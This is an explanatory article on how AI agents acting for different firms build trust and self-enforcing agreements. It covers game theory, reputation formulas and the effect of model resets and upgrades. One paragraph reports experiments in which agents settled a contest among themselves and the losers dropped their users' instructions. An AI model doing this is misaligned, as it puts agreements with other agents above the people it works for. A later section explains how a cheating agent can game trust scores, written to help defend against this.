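# Trust and Treaty-like Agreements Between AI Agents

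## What trust and agreement mean between two AI agents

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps and acts on its own, usually for someone. Companies have begun to let agents buy, sell and bargain for them, so agents increasingly deal with agents that work for someone else. When two agents deal with each other repeatedly, each has to judge how far it can rely on the other, and they may need terms that outlast a single trade. Merchants and states have long faced this problem. Some of their solutions also work for agents, but others depend on things that agents mostly lack, such as a permanent name.

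In a hypothetical case, a weather-forecasting firm and an animation studio each own a cluster of computers. The forecaster runs short of machines in storm season and the studio runs short in the weeks before a film is due, but each has idle machines for much of the year. Each firm puts an agent in charge of its cluster, and the two agents lend each other capacity month after month. The firm an agent acts for is its principal, and the other agent is its counterparty.

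Trust is willingness to rely on a counterparty despite the risk, and an agent shows it by what it leaves unchecked or puts at stake. If the forecaster's agent sends a hurricane simulation to the studio's machines, it trusts the studio's agent if it keeps no backup, but not if it keeps a full one, however friendly their messages are. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a survey of what can go wrong when AI systems interact, attributes failures to deliver to both strategic incentives and incompetence. The simulation would fail whether the studio's agent took its machines back because rendering paid better that week or because it had botched its own schedule.

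An agent can also keep a trust estimate, a number for how reliable its counterparty is, and update it after each dealing. This estimate can differ from trust itself, since an agent may rate a counterparty highly and still risk nothing on it. Reputation is information about an agent's past conduct towards others, available to those who have not dealt with it. The forecaster's agent can check its own logs to see how the studio behaved in March, but a third firm that has never lent the studio anything has to learn this from someone else.

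Suppose the two agents now agree that each will free a hundred machines a month for the other over the next two years, with priority for the forecaster during storm warnings. If they can't count on a common authority to enforce this, they have made a treaty-like agreement, meaning lasting mutual commitments between two agents, kept without a reliable enforcer above them. The agreement resembles a treaty because it lacks that enforcer. *Farewell to Westphalia* (2025), a work on governance by blockchain communities, describes treaties as effectively contracts whose parties are often outside any higher legal framework.

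### Why a promise changes nothing in a single round

Lending in any one month is a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each firm gets 1 unit of value from its own cluster in an ordinary month. When one firm frees machines for the other, the lender loses 1 unit and the borrower gains 2, because the machines arrive when the borrower needs them most. Both agents fix their schedules at the start of the month, before either can see what the other has done. Cooperating means freeing the machines, and defecting means keeping them.

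If both cooperate, each ends the month with 1 − 1 + 2 = 2. If both defect, each has 1. A lone defector gets 1 + 2 = 3, and its victim is left with 1 − 1 = 0. The forecaster's payoff stands first in each cell:

| | Studio cooperates | Studio defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Forecaster cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Forecaster defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the studio cooperates, the forecaster gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If the studio defects, the forecaster gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defection dominates because it yields 1 more whatever the studio does. The studio's agent faces the same payoffs, so two agents that each look after their own principal end up with 1 apiece when they could have had 2. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang et al., 2026) uses these same payoffs and reports that recent language models do defect in single rounds.

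If the studio's agent sends a message promising to cooperate, the payoffs in all four cells stay the same. The forecaster's agent defects whether or not it believes the message. If it does, it expects 3 from defecting and 2 from cooperating. It also has little reason to believe the promise, because the studio's agent would gain by sending the same message and then keeping its machines. Economists call such messages cheap talk.

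A promise starts to matter once breaking it brings a penalty. A breach is conduct that the terms of an agreement forbid, or failure to do what they require. Suppose that a breach lowers the payoff to the agent's side by p units. Defecting then yields 3 − p against 2 for cooperating if the other side cooperates, and 1 − p against 0 if it doesn't, so cooperation is the better choice in both cases when p is above 1. This fits the definition in *Multi-Agent Risks*, where an actor commits when it binds itself to a course of action so that going back on it is impossible or brings a loss, and the commitment is credible when others believe that the actor will follow through. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) listed constructing such commitments as one of four tasks for research on cooperation among AI systems, alongside understanding other agents, communicating with them and building institutions.

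The game doesn't account for partial lending, machine breakdowns, or agents renegotiating or withdrawing. The forum post *Why another round of prisoner's dilemma is unlikely to be helpful* argues that more experiments of this type are unlikely to teach much, and that researchers should instead work out which properties of agents lead to which outcomes. That criticism of experiments seems fair, but the game is still useful for measuring the temptation that an agreement has to outweigh, here 1 unit a month.

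### Self-enforcing terms, outside enforcers and two lookalikes

A self-enforcing agreement is one that each side keeps because it would lose more than it gained by breaking it. That loss can come from the agents' own dealings, so nobody outside has to notice the breach or care about it. The studio's agent frees its machines in March because the forecaster's agent would otherwise lend nothing in April, when the film is due.

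Under external enforcement, a third party or a piece of software carries out the terms or penalises a breach. Courts are the familiar example, and *AgentCity* (2026), a proposal for governing economies of agents, quotes Thomas Hobbes on why one might want them: "covenants, without the sword, are but words." But courts are poorly suited to agents. *The Agent Economy* (2026) points out that nobody can sue an agent or compel it to testify, and that shutting it down is about the only penalty for a breach.

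*The Agent Economy* proposes smart contracts instead. A smart contract is a program that automatically carries out the terms of an agreement on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party controls. In the paper's example, one agent hires another to do a computation. The hiring agent deposits its payment in the contract. The other agent does the computation and submits a cryptographic proof that it finished, and the contract checks the proof and releases the payment. The agents don't have to trust each other, but both have to trust the contract's code and the blockchain it runs on.

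This suits a job that leaves proof it was done. Much of what the forecaster wants from the studio leaves no proof: that machines come promptly in a storm, that nobody copies the data on them, and that the studio's agent doesn't exaggerate its own needs. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) also points out that any enforcer, human or software, has to know what the agents agreed to. The paper proposes a contract in the ordinary sense, a record outside both agents that each can read and sign off on.

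A treaty between states about AI differs from an agreement between agents, because governments are the parties and AI is the subject matter. The states are still the parties when an agent is built to obey a treaty that binds its state, an idea known as treaty-following AI. General rules of conduct for agents also differ from agreements between them. Vincent Boulanin, Alexander Blanchard and Diego Lopes da Silva, of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), call for a "social contract" for AI agents, meaning behavioural norms that guide and constrain how agents interact. Such norms would shape what the forecaster's and the studio's agents may agree on, but wouldn't settle who gets the machines in August.

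Ordinary contracts negotiated by software more closely resemble treaty-like agreements between AI agents, but they bind companies. OODA Loop's *An AI just negotiated a contract for the first time ever* (2023) describes a 2023 demonstration in which the British firm Luminance had its AI negotiate a contract with another AI, from opening the document in Word to sending it for electronic signature. If one company breaks such a contract, the other can go to court, and the use of a program to negotiate the terms raises no special legal difficulty.

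In practice, the line between contracts and treaty-like agreements is unclear. The forecaster and the studio may well have signed a framework contract, but under it their agents will settle dozens of things that no lawyer drafted, such as how to make up for a lost night of rendering. Nobody would sue over those, so they are treaty-like terms under an ordinary contract. Even for plain purchases, going to court can be impractical. The American Arbitration Association's *AAA® and Industry Leaders Launch Legal Protocol for Agentic Commerce* (2026) describes deals between agents as typically lacking verifiable terms, a clear jurisdiction and a known path to recourse. The association was launching a product to fill that gap, so it had a reason to overstate it.

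### What makes AI agents unusual parties

Game theory applies in principle to any player, but *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (2023) observes that most theorists have had in mind humans or institutions whose decisions humans make. Conitzer and Oesterheld argue in *Foundations of Cooperative AI* that AI agents differ from the players game theory traditionally studies, and that these differences create both opportunities and problems.

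An agent's operator can delete it after a breach and start a new one with a clean record, whereas a merchant who cheats remains the same person. For this reason, Wyse and colleagues consider an agent's promises especially weak, and *Multi-Agent Risks* expects agents to attract little trust by default. The survey suggests giving agents unique identifiers so that reputations can be tied to them. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), a set of experiments by the company that develops the Claude models, describes agents as entering the market with "no reputation to lose, no court to appeal to". How much this matters depends on what is behind the agent. An anonymous trading bot can vanish overnight, but the studio can't easily disguise its data centre, even if it replaces its agent.

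Copying also produces parties that resemble each other far more than people do. When Anthropic had 30 agents running on the same model build a game, 18 of them chose the same name for their branch of the code. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with communication, the agents all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same moment. If the forecaster and the studio run their agents on the same model, the two agents are likely to make the same misjudgements.

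Resetting an agent erases its memory of what it agreed to, unless the terms are stored in an outside record. Replacing the underlying model can change the agent's conduct even if its memory stays intact. Anthropic gave three copies of a model contradictory instructions for one shared piece of software and let them find out about each other. With Claude Mythos 5, 98 per cent of the runs ended in a truce. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs ended by force or never settled. So the studio's good record over two years may be of little use to the forecaster just after an upgrade.

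However, agents can be far more transparent than people. In theory one agent can read another's code, and *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* analyses what happens when one player can give up some of its payoff to run the other's program and learn its move in advance. *Multi-Agent Risks* adds that an AI system could credibly commit to erasing private information, which no human can do at will. But according to the same survey, agents reading each other's code has yet to find practical applications. This is understandable, since the studio in the example would hardly give the forecaster its competitor-sensitive instructions, and a large language model consists mostly of numerical weights that nobody can read like a program. Logs of what the agent did are easier to share.

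An agent's promises are more credible when its principal has assets and an address and can be taken to court. Wyse and colleagues stress that an agent must put its principal's interests first, so one with access to its user's bank account shouldn't accept a poor deal because the counterparty asked politely. But a principal can also overrule its agent after a deal is made. *Multi-Agent Risks* concludes that some automated commitments may be credible only to the extent that no human can intervene, so the supervision that protects the studio from its own agent also weakens what that agent can promise. Agents can also keep agreements at their principals' expense. In several of Anthropic's runs with Mythos 5, the agents held a performance contest among themselves, and the losers honoured the result by giving up what their users had told them to do.

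### How far practice has got

Deals between AI agents today are mostly small and quickly completed. *Trust Without Trusting* (2026) cites one marketplace that reports 69,000 bots, 165 million transactions and a total volume of $50 million, with no shared system of trust among the bots. The average transaction is therefore about 30 cents, so being cheated occasionally costs little. Exame's *Duas IAs podem fechar um acordo sozinhas?* (2026) reports that 69 agents in Anthropic's Project Deal closed 186 trades in employees' belongings, worth just over $4,000 in total.

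The companies involved make larger claims. ClawBank and Shodai, two firms that sell infrastructure for agents, announced that two incorporated agents had negotiated, signed and executed a contract that is both legal text and runnable code. Unchained's *ClawBank and Shodai say two AI agents have signed the first Ricardian contract* reports that the contract was for a logo and had a single milestone. The companies say ClawBank's own agents did the negotiating. In Russia, Argumenty i Fakty's *AI Journey. ИИ-агенты впервые заключили сделку* covers a purchase of chemicals for fertiliser, worth tens of millions of roubles, between the agents of an Indian and a Russian party. People watched the whole exchange and approved the deal at the end.

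One reported case does extend over time. According to The Paypers' *Bank of Bots rolls out financial infrastructure for AI agents*, the US company Bank of Bots says that an agent applied for a loan, signed for it with its own cryptographic key and will manage the repayments. However, the agent owes the money to a firm, and a human operator completed the identity check. Cognizant, an IT services company that offers a workaround, is more cautious. Its post *A Deterministic Arbiter for Transactions in an Agentic Marketplace* (2026) calls systems in which agents complete transactions themselves "not practical yet", partly because people don't trust agents to negotiate binding prices.

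As of October 2026, there appears to be no public record of a lasting agreement between agents that answer to independent principals. Some may exist in private, since two firms whose agents share a cluster would have little reason to announce it. The closest documented case is probably the truces in Anthropic's experiment, which arose within four-hour runs among copies of a single model, on machines that one company had set up.

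## Why repeated dealing can make promises worth keeping

In a single month, the forecaster's agent gains 1 unit by keeping its machines, whatever it has promised. But if it expects to need the studio's machines again, it also risks losing access to them. According to *A Theory of Self-Enforcing Agreements* (Telser, 1980), a party stops cooperating if and only if its immediate gain from stopping exceeds the expected present value of continuing.

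### How likely the next dealing has to be

Suppose each agent lends every month until the other fails to, and after that neither ever lends again. Game theorists call this rule a grim trigger. Let δ, the continuation probability, be the chance that the two agents deal again after the current month.

If both keep lending, each expects 2 now, 2δ from next month, 2δ² from the month after and so on, which adds up to 2/(1 − δ). An agent that defects gets 3 now and then 1 in every later month, or 3 + δ/(1 − δ) in all. Keeping the promise is at least as good when

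2/(1 − δ) ≥ 3 + δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 2 ≥ 3 − 2δ, so δ must be at least 1/2. For other payoffs, the threshold is the gain from defecting against a cooperator, divided by the difference between a lone defector's payoff and the payoff when both defect. Here that is (3 − 2)/(3 − 1) = 1/2.

An agent that breaches gains 1 extra unit once and loses 1 unit in every later month. The expected number of later months is δ/(1 − δ), which is 1 when δ is 1/2 and 9 when δ is 0.9. Like the penalty p in the single-round game, the expected loss must exceed 1 to deter a breach.

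The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* notes that it makes little mathematical difference whether δ is the chance of another round or a discount on later payoffs. If both apply, δ is the product of the two. So if the forecaster's operator scores its agent only on this month's costs, the agent behaves as if δ were zero, even if the two firms will be neighbours for decades.

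The same reasoning supports many arrangements besides full cooperation. According to the folk theorem, sufficiently patient players can sustain almost any average payoffs the game can produce, as long as each side gets more than it could secure on its own. Permanent defection is also stable, since neither agent gains by being the only one to lend.

Unequal deals can also be stable, so the fact that an agreement between two agents has lasted is not evidence that it is fair. Suppose the studio lends every month but the forecaster lends only two months in three, and any departure from this pattern ends the lending for good. The forecaster averages 2.33 units a month and the studio 1.33. The studio would prefer an even deal, but 1.33 is better than the 1 it gets without lending, and if δ is above about 0.83, it never gains by breaking the arrangement.

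### Tit-for-tat and its tournaments

Tit-for-tat is milder than the grim trigger. It cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. With the lending payoffs, it needs the same δ of 1/2. An agent that skips one month and then resumes lending gets 3 and then 0 instead of 2 and 2, and the second month happens only with probability δ.

The political scientist Robert Axelrod made the tit-for-tat rule famous. *The Evolution of Cooperation* (Axelrod, 1984) describes how he invited game theorists to submit programs to play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Fourteen entries and a program that moved at random each played all the others, and tit-for-tat, the simplest entry, scored the most points. Axelrod published the results and invited new entries, and tit-for-tat won again among the 62 he received. He credited its success to never defecting first, retaliating at once, forgiving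 afterwards and being easy to understand.

Later work has made this victory look less general. In *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015) took the scores from the first tournament and split the 15 programs into three groups of five in all 756,756 possible ways, with the group winners meeting in a final each time. Tit-for-tat won 11 per cent of these tournaments, while two other programs won 30 and 25 per cent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, tit-for-tat came fourteenth out of fifty in a close replication of the original tournament, hosted about twenty years later by the IEEE, an engineering association.

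Starting out cooperatively held up better, with the eight programs that Axelrod classed as "nice" because they didn't defect first winning 99.7 per cent of the rearranged tournaments. But the two most successful of them don't seem to have been nice to the end. Each match in the first tournament lasted exactly 200 rounds, with 3 points each for mutual cooperation, 5 for a lone defector, 0 for its victim and 1 each for mutual defection. Against tit-for-tat, both programs scored 600 to its 595. Cooperation for 198 rounds, followed by the other program defecting in the last two, would produce those totals (594 + 5 + 1 against 594 + 0 + 1).

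### Why a fixed end date is a problem

The agreement between the forecaster and the studio runs for two years, so both agents know that month 24 is the last. A breach in that month has no later consequences, so both defect. In month 23, each agent expects the other to defect next month whatever happens, so it has no reason to lend then either. The same reasoning applies to every earlier month, so in theory a two-year agreement with a known end fails from the start.

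In practice, people in long games of fixed length mostly cooperate until the last few rounds, as the two programs in Axelrod's tournament apparently did. The argument for total collapse requires each player to be certain that the other is rational, that the other is certain of this too, and so on. It also requires them to stay certain after 20 months of lending that the theory rules out. If the forecaster's agent sees even a small chance that the studio's agent will simply keep reciprocating, its best choice can be to lend for most of the term. More realistically, the two-year agreement might run into trouble in its last month or two.

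The agents can avoid a known last month by letting the agreement renew every month unless one side cancels. Some philosophers have objected that any upper limit on the number of dealings would start the unravelling, and there is some limit, since two clusters won't lend to each other for a thousand years. The Stanford Encyclopedia replies that this argument works only if both sides know precisely when the future becomes too short to matter, which they rarely do. A notice period does bring the problem back on a small scale. If the studio has to give a month's notice, both agents know that month is the last, so the forecaster would be wise not to have an important simulation on the studio's machines then.

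### Accidents, retaliation and forgiveness

Tit-for-tat handles accidents badly, which matters a great deal for computers because they break down. Suppose the studio's cooling system fails in May, so the studio can't free its machines. The forecaster's agent retaliates in June. The studio's agent, which lent as usual in June, retaliates in July, and the two take turns from then on. Each averages 1.5 units a month, which is a loss of half of what they gained by cooperating. Further accidents can end the alternation or turn it into mutual defection, but over a long game the average stays at 1.5 however rare the accidents are.

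The grim trigger works even worse when failures are accidental. If each side has a 2 per cent chance of an accidental failure in any month, lending has only about a 38 per cent chance of surviving two years.

One repair is to forgive some defections at random. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives Per Molander's formula for how often a player can do this before a stingier rival starts to profit. With the lending payoffs, the limit is half the time, but only in a very long game. If an agent forgives a fraction g of defections, each breach lowers the chance of a loan next month by 1 − g. A loan is worth 2 units to the borrower and skipping one saves the lender 1, so forgiveness is safe only while 2δ(1 − g) is at least 1. An agent can therefore forgive at most 44 per cent of defections at δ = 0.9, about 17 per cent at δ = 0.6, and none at the threshold of δ = 1/2.

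Another repair is a punishment with a fixed length. Suppose that after any missed month both agents stop lending for two months and then start again. An agent that breaches still gains 1 unit but now loses only δ + δ², which is enough to deter it when δ is at least 0.62. A one-month suspension would never be enough, because the agent would lose only δ, which is less than 1. Such clauses seem well suited to agents, since a suspension is easy to write down and both sides can tell when it is over.

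An agent that knows a failure was its own fault can also make amends. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes players, studied by Robert Sugden, who respond to their own mistaken defections by cooperating more than they otherwise would. If the studio's agent accepts the June retaliation and lends anyway in July, the feud ends after one round. Omega Tit for Tat, one of the two top programs in the later replication of Axelrod's tournament, instead tracked how long the players had been trading defections and cooperated once the count passed a limit.

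Some evidence suggests that leniency helps when players can defect by accident. In a tournament where every move had a 10 per cent chance of being flipped, tit-for-tat finished sixth out of 21, behind a version that retaliates only after two defections in a row. But leniency becomes harder to justify as errors become more common, because there is no reason to cooperate with a player whose moves are mostly random.

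All of this assumes that the agents can recognise an accidental violation and treat it as one. Telser (1987), in the book chapter *A theory of self-enforcing agreements*, stresses that no third party decides whether a violation was wilful. The victim's only recourse is to end the agreement. In May, the forecaster's agent sees only that its machines didn't come, not why.

### What δ means when the counterparty is a program

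Axelrod assumed that players recognise each other and remember their past dealings. With AI agents, a reset can break that assumption, and a new model may respond differently even if it remembers. *Synergy* (2026), a proposed design for general-purpose agents, describes the extreme case in which agents have no lasting identity, so every interaction starts afresh and every relationship ends with the session. δ is then zero, and the agents are playing the single-round game again.

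For AI agents, the relevant δ is the probability that the same counterparty returns with its memory and its policy (how it responds to what others do) intact. If the studio's agent has forgotten a breach from March, the forecaster gets the same treatment in April whether or not it cheated. April's payoff then has no bearing on whether cheating in March is worthwhile, even though the two agents are still dealing with each other.

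Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of another dealing next month is 0.9, the chance that the studio's agent keeps its memory is 0.8, and the chance that nobody replaces its model is 0.6. If these are independent, δ is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.6, or about 0.43. Because that is below 1/2, the forecaster's agent does better by cheating, even though the two firms have a 90% chance of dealing again next month. It gains 1 unit by cheating and loses future dealings worth about 0.76 units.

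The independence assumption probably makes the result a little too pessimistic, because an upgrade may itself erase the memory. The 0.6 also implies a new model every two and a half months on average. An operator who always wants the newest model may well switch that often, but one who switches once a year would raise δ to 0.66. The number of dealings between two upgrades is what matters. If the risks accumulate evenly over time and the agents lend weekly instead of monthly, the same numbers give a δ of 0.81 per dealing. Splitting a large favour into small ones is therefore a simple way to make promises credible, though it won't work for a hurricane simulation that needs every machine at once.

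Whether an agent with a new model is still the same agent depends on why one asks. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026) locates an agent's identity in its memory, its identity record and its own code, and treats the model as a part that its operator can swap. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) similarly counts an agent's commitments as part of the memory that makes up its continuing identity. This definition is sensible for working out who owes what, but it isn't enough to explain the incentive to cooperate, because the forecaster's agent also needs to know whether the new model will retaliate. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* itself separates the question of what an agent's identity is from the question of how faithfully a running agent acts it out.

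### Who pays when names are free

So far, the studio's agent has come back under its own name. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, asked what happens when participants can easily change their names. They were thinking of online auctions and support forums, where someone with a bad record could register again under a new name within minutes.

In their model, members of a large population meet in random pairs each round and play a prisoner's dilemma. The payoffs are those of the lending game, minus 1 in every cell. Everyone can look up the full history of every name. A fraction α of the players leaves after each round and is replaced by newcomers, so 1 − α takes the place of δ. If nobody can change names, players can defect against anyone who misbehaved last time, and full cooperation is stable as long as α is at most 1/2, the same threshold as before.

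Punishing a known cheat fails when new names are free, because the cheat can return under a new name and be welcomed as a newcomer. The players could threaten to stop cooperating altogether after a single defection by anyone. This works in theory, but one accidental defection would end cooperation for everyone. The solution that survives occasional errors is for newcomers to cooperate with established players, who defect against them some of the time. A cheat who takes a new name has to go through this treatment again, which removes the gain from cheating.

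This arrangement also penalizes honest newcomers, but Friedman and Resnick prove that in a large population with occasional errors, no stable arrangement does much better. To deter cheating, an established name must be worth more than a new one by at least the gain from cheating. Honest beginners must start with the same low-value name as returning cheats because nobody can tell them apart. When errors are rare, the average payoff per round falls from 1 to 1 − α/(2 − α), where α is the share of players who leave each round. The loss is therefore small when agents stay for a long time and considerably larger when they come and go. If a tenth leave each round, the average payoff is about 0.95, a loss of about half a unit over a player's whole stay. If nearly a third leave, it is about 0.82.

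Dues can take many forms. Friedman and Resnick mention sellers who wait for a newcomer's cheque to clear before posting the goods, and trading-card collectors who expect the person without a reputation to send a card first. In a pool of firms that share computers, a new agent might have to lend for a few months before it may borrow. Letting newcomers begin with small loans is gentler, but in the model it is less efficient because the established members get nothing out of it.

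*Tempting the Agent* (2026) studies this problem in markets for AI agents. In its model, an agent that takes a new identity loses both its reputation score and the length of the record behind it. When reputation builds slowly, this loss is a strong deterrent, but honest newcomers also wait longer for decent terms.

The forecaster and the studio can't escape their records by taking new names, but an agent in a pair may be able to escape its record by changing partners. If it can immediately find a new partner who knows nothing about it, new relationships have to start with some disadvantage, or no agent would stay in an old one. Turnover reduces cooperation even when agents can see each other's records. Tewolde and colleagues found that repetition-based cooperation between language models fell sharply when their partners varied.

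### Which remedies restore the condition

A stable identity is the obvious remedy when participants can easily change names. Friedman and Resnick propose an intermediary that issues each participant one lasting identifier per market, using cryptography so that even the intermediary can't link the identifier to the person. Anyone without one looks suspicious, so everybody gets one, and this restores full cooperation in their model. For AI agents, the identifier would have to belong to the principal. If every copy of an agent could get its own, an operator could keep getting new names by making more copies.

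Entry fees work less well. A fee high enough to deter a rich operator keeps poor ones out, and Friedman and Resnick show that even the best fee may exclude some honest players and still fail to deter the richest. A bond that a cheat forfeits is fairer to honest newcomers, but it needs an authority to decide when it is forfeited, and treaty-like agreements arise where there is no such authority.

Even a perfect identity scheme would leave δ below the threshold in the example. If the same counterparty were certain to return every month, δ would rise only to 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. The other remedies address the remaining two problems. A record of terms and breaches that neither agent can lose would make up for the missing memory. An obligation that binds the principal and passes to any successor model would no longer be cancelled when the model is replaced. The table applies each remedy to the invented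 numbers, assuming it works perfectly. The last column gives the shortest suspension of lending that would still deter a breach.

| Remedy | δ | Shortest suspension that deters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.43 | none is long enough |
| Counterparty certain to return | 0.48 | none is long enough |
| Lasting record | 0.54 | 4 months |
| Successor models honour the terms | 0.72 | 2 months |
| Lasting record and successors honour the terms | 0.90 | 2 months |

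The record alone is barely enough to pass the test. With δ at 0.54, an agent can forgive only about 7 per cent of defections before cheating becomes worthwhile, which is not much for clusters that sometimes overheat. Binding the successors helps more in this example because frequent upgrades were the largest risk. It also removes a last-round problem, since any date the studio set for retiring its model would otherwise be a known end to the game.

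But an obligation on successors is itself a promise, and the studio's management could break it by instructing the new model to ignore the old terms. Whether it would do so depends on the firm making the same kind of comparison as Telser's. That comparison seems more favourable to keeping the promise, because the firm keeps its data centre and its own memory through every upgrade, and its chance of dealing with the forecaster again is the full 0.9. The agent must also act on that longer horizon. The two factors that reduced δ to 0.43 matter much less if the forecaster's agent expects the studio itself to remember a breach and to instruct whatever model comes next.

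## How an agent turns past dealings into a trust estimate

The forecaster's agent can work out from δ whether lending is in the studio's interest. It has to rely on past dealings to judge whether the studio's agent will see this, and whether the studio's machines will be running when a storm comes. A few simple rules turn a record of those dealings into a trust estimate.

### Counting good and bad dealings

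The obvious number is the share of dealings that went well, but it gives a perfect score after one good month. Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, proposed a more cautious formula for online markets. With g good dealings and b bad ones, the estimate is

(g + 1)/(g + b + 2).

An agent that has never dealt with its counterparty starts with a trust estimate of 1/2. Eight good dealings raise the estimate to 9/10, or 0.90, and a bad dealing after that lowers it to 9/11, or 0.82.

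The formula comes from the beta distribution, a family of curves over the numbers between 0 and 1. The agent assumes that the counterparty has a fixed but unknown chance of keeping its word, and that every value of that chance is equally likely at the start. Each dealing makes some values more likely and others less, and the estimate is the average of all the values, weighted by how likely each one is. This gives the same result as starting the counts with one imaginary good dealing and one imaginary bad one. A dealing can also be partly good. If the studio frees half the machines it promised, the forecaster's agent can add 0.5 to both the good count and the bad count.

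ElSalamouny et al. (2009) call the trust model static because it represents all of a party's behaviour with one unchanging probability. This assumption is the model's weak point, since the studio may replace its agent's AI model between March and April. To allow for such changes, Jøsang and Ismail include a forgetting factor, a number below 1 that multiplies all the old counts whenever a new dealing is added. With a factor of 0.9, eight good dealings count as about 5.7. The estimate is then 0.87, and one bad dealing lowers it to 0.75. With this factor, the counts can never add up to more than 10, so the estimate stays below 11/12 however long the counterparty behaves well.

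A moving average is simpler still. The agent multiplies its old estimate by 0.7 and adds 0.3 only if the latest dealing was good. Starting from 0.5, three good dealings raise the estimate to 0.65, 0.76 and then 0.83, and one bad dealing then cuts it to 0.58. A bad dealing always cuts the estimate by 30 per cent, however many good dealings came before it.

| Rule | After 3 good dealings | Then 1 bad | After 8 good dealings | Then 1 bad |
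|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta formula | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Beta formula, forgetting factor 0.9 | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Moving average, 0.7 on the past | 0.83 | 0.58 | 0.97 | 0.68 |

The right rule for the forecaster depends on how often the studio's agent changes. A rule that updates quickly soon lowers the trust estimate when a new model behaves worse than the old one, but it also lowers the estimate too much after a single cooling failure in an otherwise good year.

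### Asking other agents

A trust estimate of 0.5 can mean that two agents have never met, or that one has kept its word in 100 of 200 dealings. *TRAVOS* (Teacy, Patel and colleagues, 2006), a trust model for software agents with different owners, attaches a confidence to each estimate. This is the probability that the counterparty's true reliability lies within a chosen margin of the estimate. With a margin of 0.1, confidence is 0.20 before any dealings, 0.34 after two good ones and 0.87 after eight good ones. If confidence is below a set minimum, the agent asks others for their counts of good and bad dealings with the same counterparty and adds them to its own.

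Adding up counts works if the witnesses are honest and the counterparty treats everyone alike, but either condition can fail. A third firm that wants the studio's idle machines for itself has a reason to call the studio unreliable, and the studio may treat its larger partners better. A dishonest witness can also exaggerate how many dealings it has seen. In one example from Teacy and colleagues, the original record alone gives an estimate of 0.66, which falls to 0.61 when the agent adds a report of about 400 evenly split dealings. If the report claims about 10,000 such dealings, the estimate falls to 0.51 and the original record hardly affects it.

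For this reason, a TRAVOS agent checks witnesses against its own later experience. Suppose a witness rates the studio at 0.7. The agent looks up every earlier time this witness gave a rating between 0.6 and 0.8, and how the rated counterparties then behaved towards the agent. If there are enough of these cases and the counterparties kept their word about 70 per cent of the time, the agent counts the report almost in full. If they kept it 20 per cent of the time, the agent gives the report little weight.

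In simulations with 20 witnesses, the witnesses' reports made the agent's estimates more accurate even when half of them lied as misleadingly as they could, reporting a reliability of 0.9 as 0.1. But when half lied and the agent had dealt with each witness only ten times, its estimates were for a while worse than if it had used only its own experience. When all the witnesses lied, the agent would have done better to assume a reliability of 0.5 for everyone.

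*FIRE* (Huynh, Jennings and Shadbolt, 2004) combines an agent's own experience and witnesses' reports with two further sources. One is a set of rules about roles written by the agent's owner, who might expect ordinary sellers to deliver slightly lower quality than agreed and government sellers to deliver what they promised. The other is references, which a counterparty collects from its past partners and shows to the agent. References are available even when the agent can't find a witness, but *FIRE* assumes that they may overstate the counterparty's performance, because a sensible counterparty shows only its best ones. The agent averages the four sources, giving more weight to those its owner considers important and to those with many consistent ratings.

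In a simulated market with 100 service providers, agents that used FIRE gained about 40 per cent more than agents that used SPORAS, an earlier reputation model. All reports in that market were honest, so the result doesn't show that FIRE can cope with lies.

Witnesses and references would help the forecaster's agent most in the first few months. After two years of lending, it has 24 dealings of its own to judge from, and nobody had a motive to distort them.

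### How a cheat keeps a good score

The agent also has to decide how high its trust estimate must be before it relies on the studio. Suppose the agent gains a quarter of its stake if the studio keeps its word and loses the whole stake if the studio doesn't. With an estimate of t, the agent's expected gain is [t/4 − (1 − t)] times the stake, so it expects to at least break even when t is 0.8 or higher.

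A counterparty that knows this threshold can exploit each rule differently. After 24 good months, the plain beta estimate is 0.96, and the studio could break its word five months in a row and stay above 0.8. Only a sixth breach would bring the estimate below the threshold. With the forgetting factor, the second breach would. Under the moving average, a single breach cuts the estimate to 0.70, but giving more weight to recent dealings also makes the estimate recover faster, so two good dealings raise it to 0.85 and the studio can cheat again.

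Another flaw in the simple versions of these rules is that they count a trivial dealing as much as a large one. Jøsang and Ismail recount how three men tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had built up good ratings by praising each other and making honest sales. The buyer became suspicious just in time to avoid being cheated.

Jøsang and Ismail suggest weighting each dealing by its value. If a loan of one machine counts a tenth as much as a loan of ten, eight good one-machine loans give an estimate of 0.64 instead of 0.90. This makes a good score harder to fake, but it won't stop an agent that lends ten machines honestly for a year and cheats when the forecaster needs a hundred.

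Under the beta formula, a newcomer's trust estimate of 0.5 is also higher than that of any agent with more bad dealings than good ones, so such an agent gains by taking a new name if it can.

### Starting small

At an estimate of 0.5, the forecaster's agent shouldn't rely on the studio at all, but if it never does, it will never learn whether the studio is reliable. The agent can solve this problem by starting with stakes small enough that losing them would do little harm, then raising them as the studio's record improves. The economist Joel Watson has modelled partnerships that grow this way while neither side knows whether the other would betray it.

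Whether a small test is informative depends on what an untrustworthy party does when little is at stake. Suppose the forecaster's agent thinks it equally likely that the studio's agent always keeps its word or that it is untrustworthy, and that an untrustworthy agent would betray half of all small loans. Two small loans go well. A trustworthy agent was certain to manage this, and an untrustworthy one had a chance of 1/4. The probability that the studio's agent is trustworthy is now

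0.5/(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.25) = 0.8,

which is just enough to justify a large loan, even if an untrustworthy agent would certainly betray it. A third good loan would raise the probability to 0.89, and the large loan would then bring an expected gain of 11 per cent of the stake.

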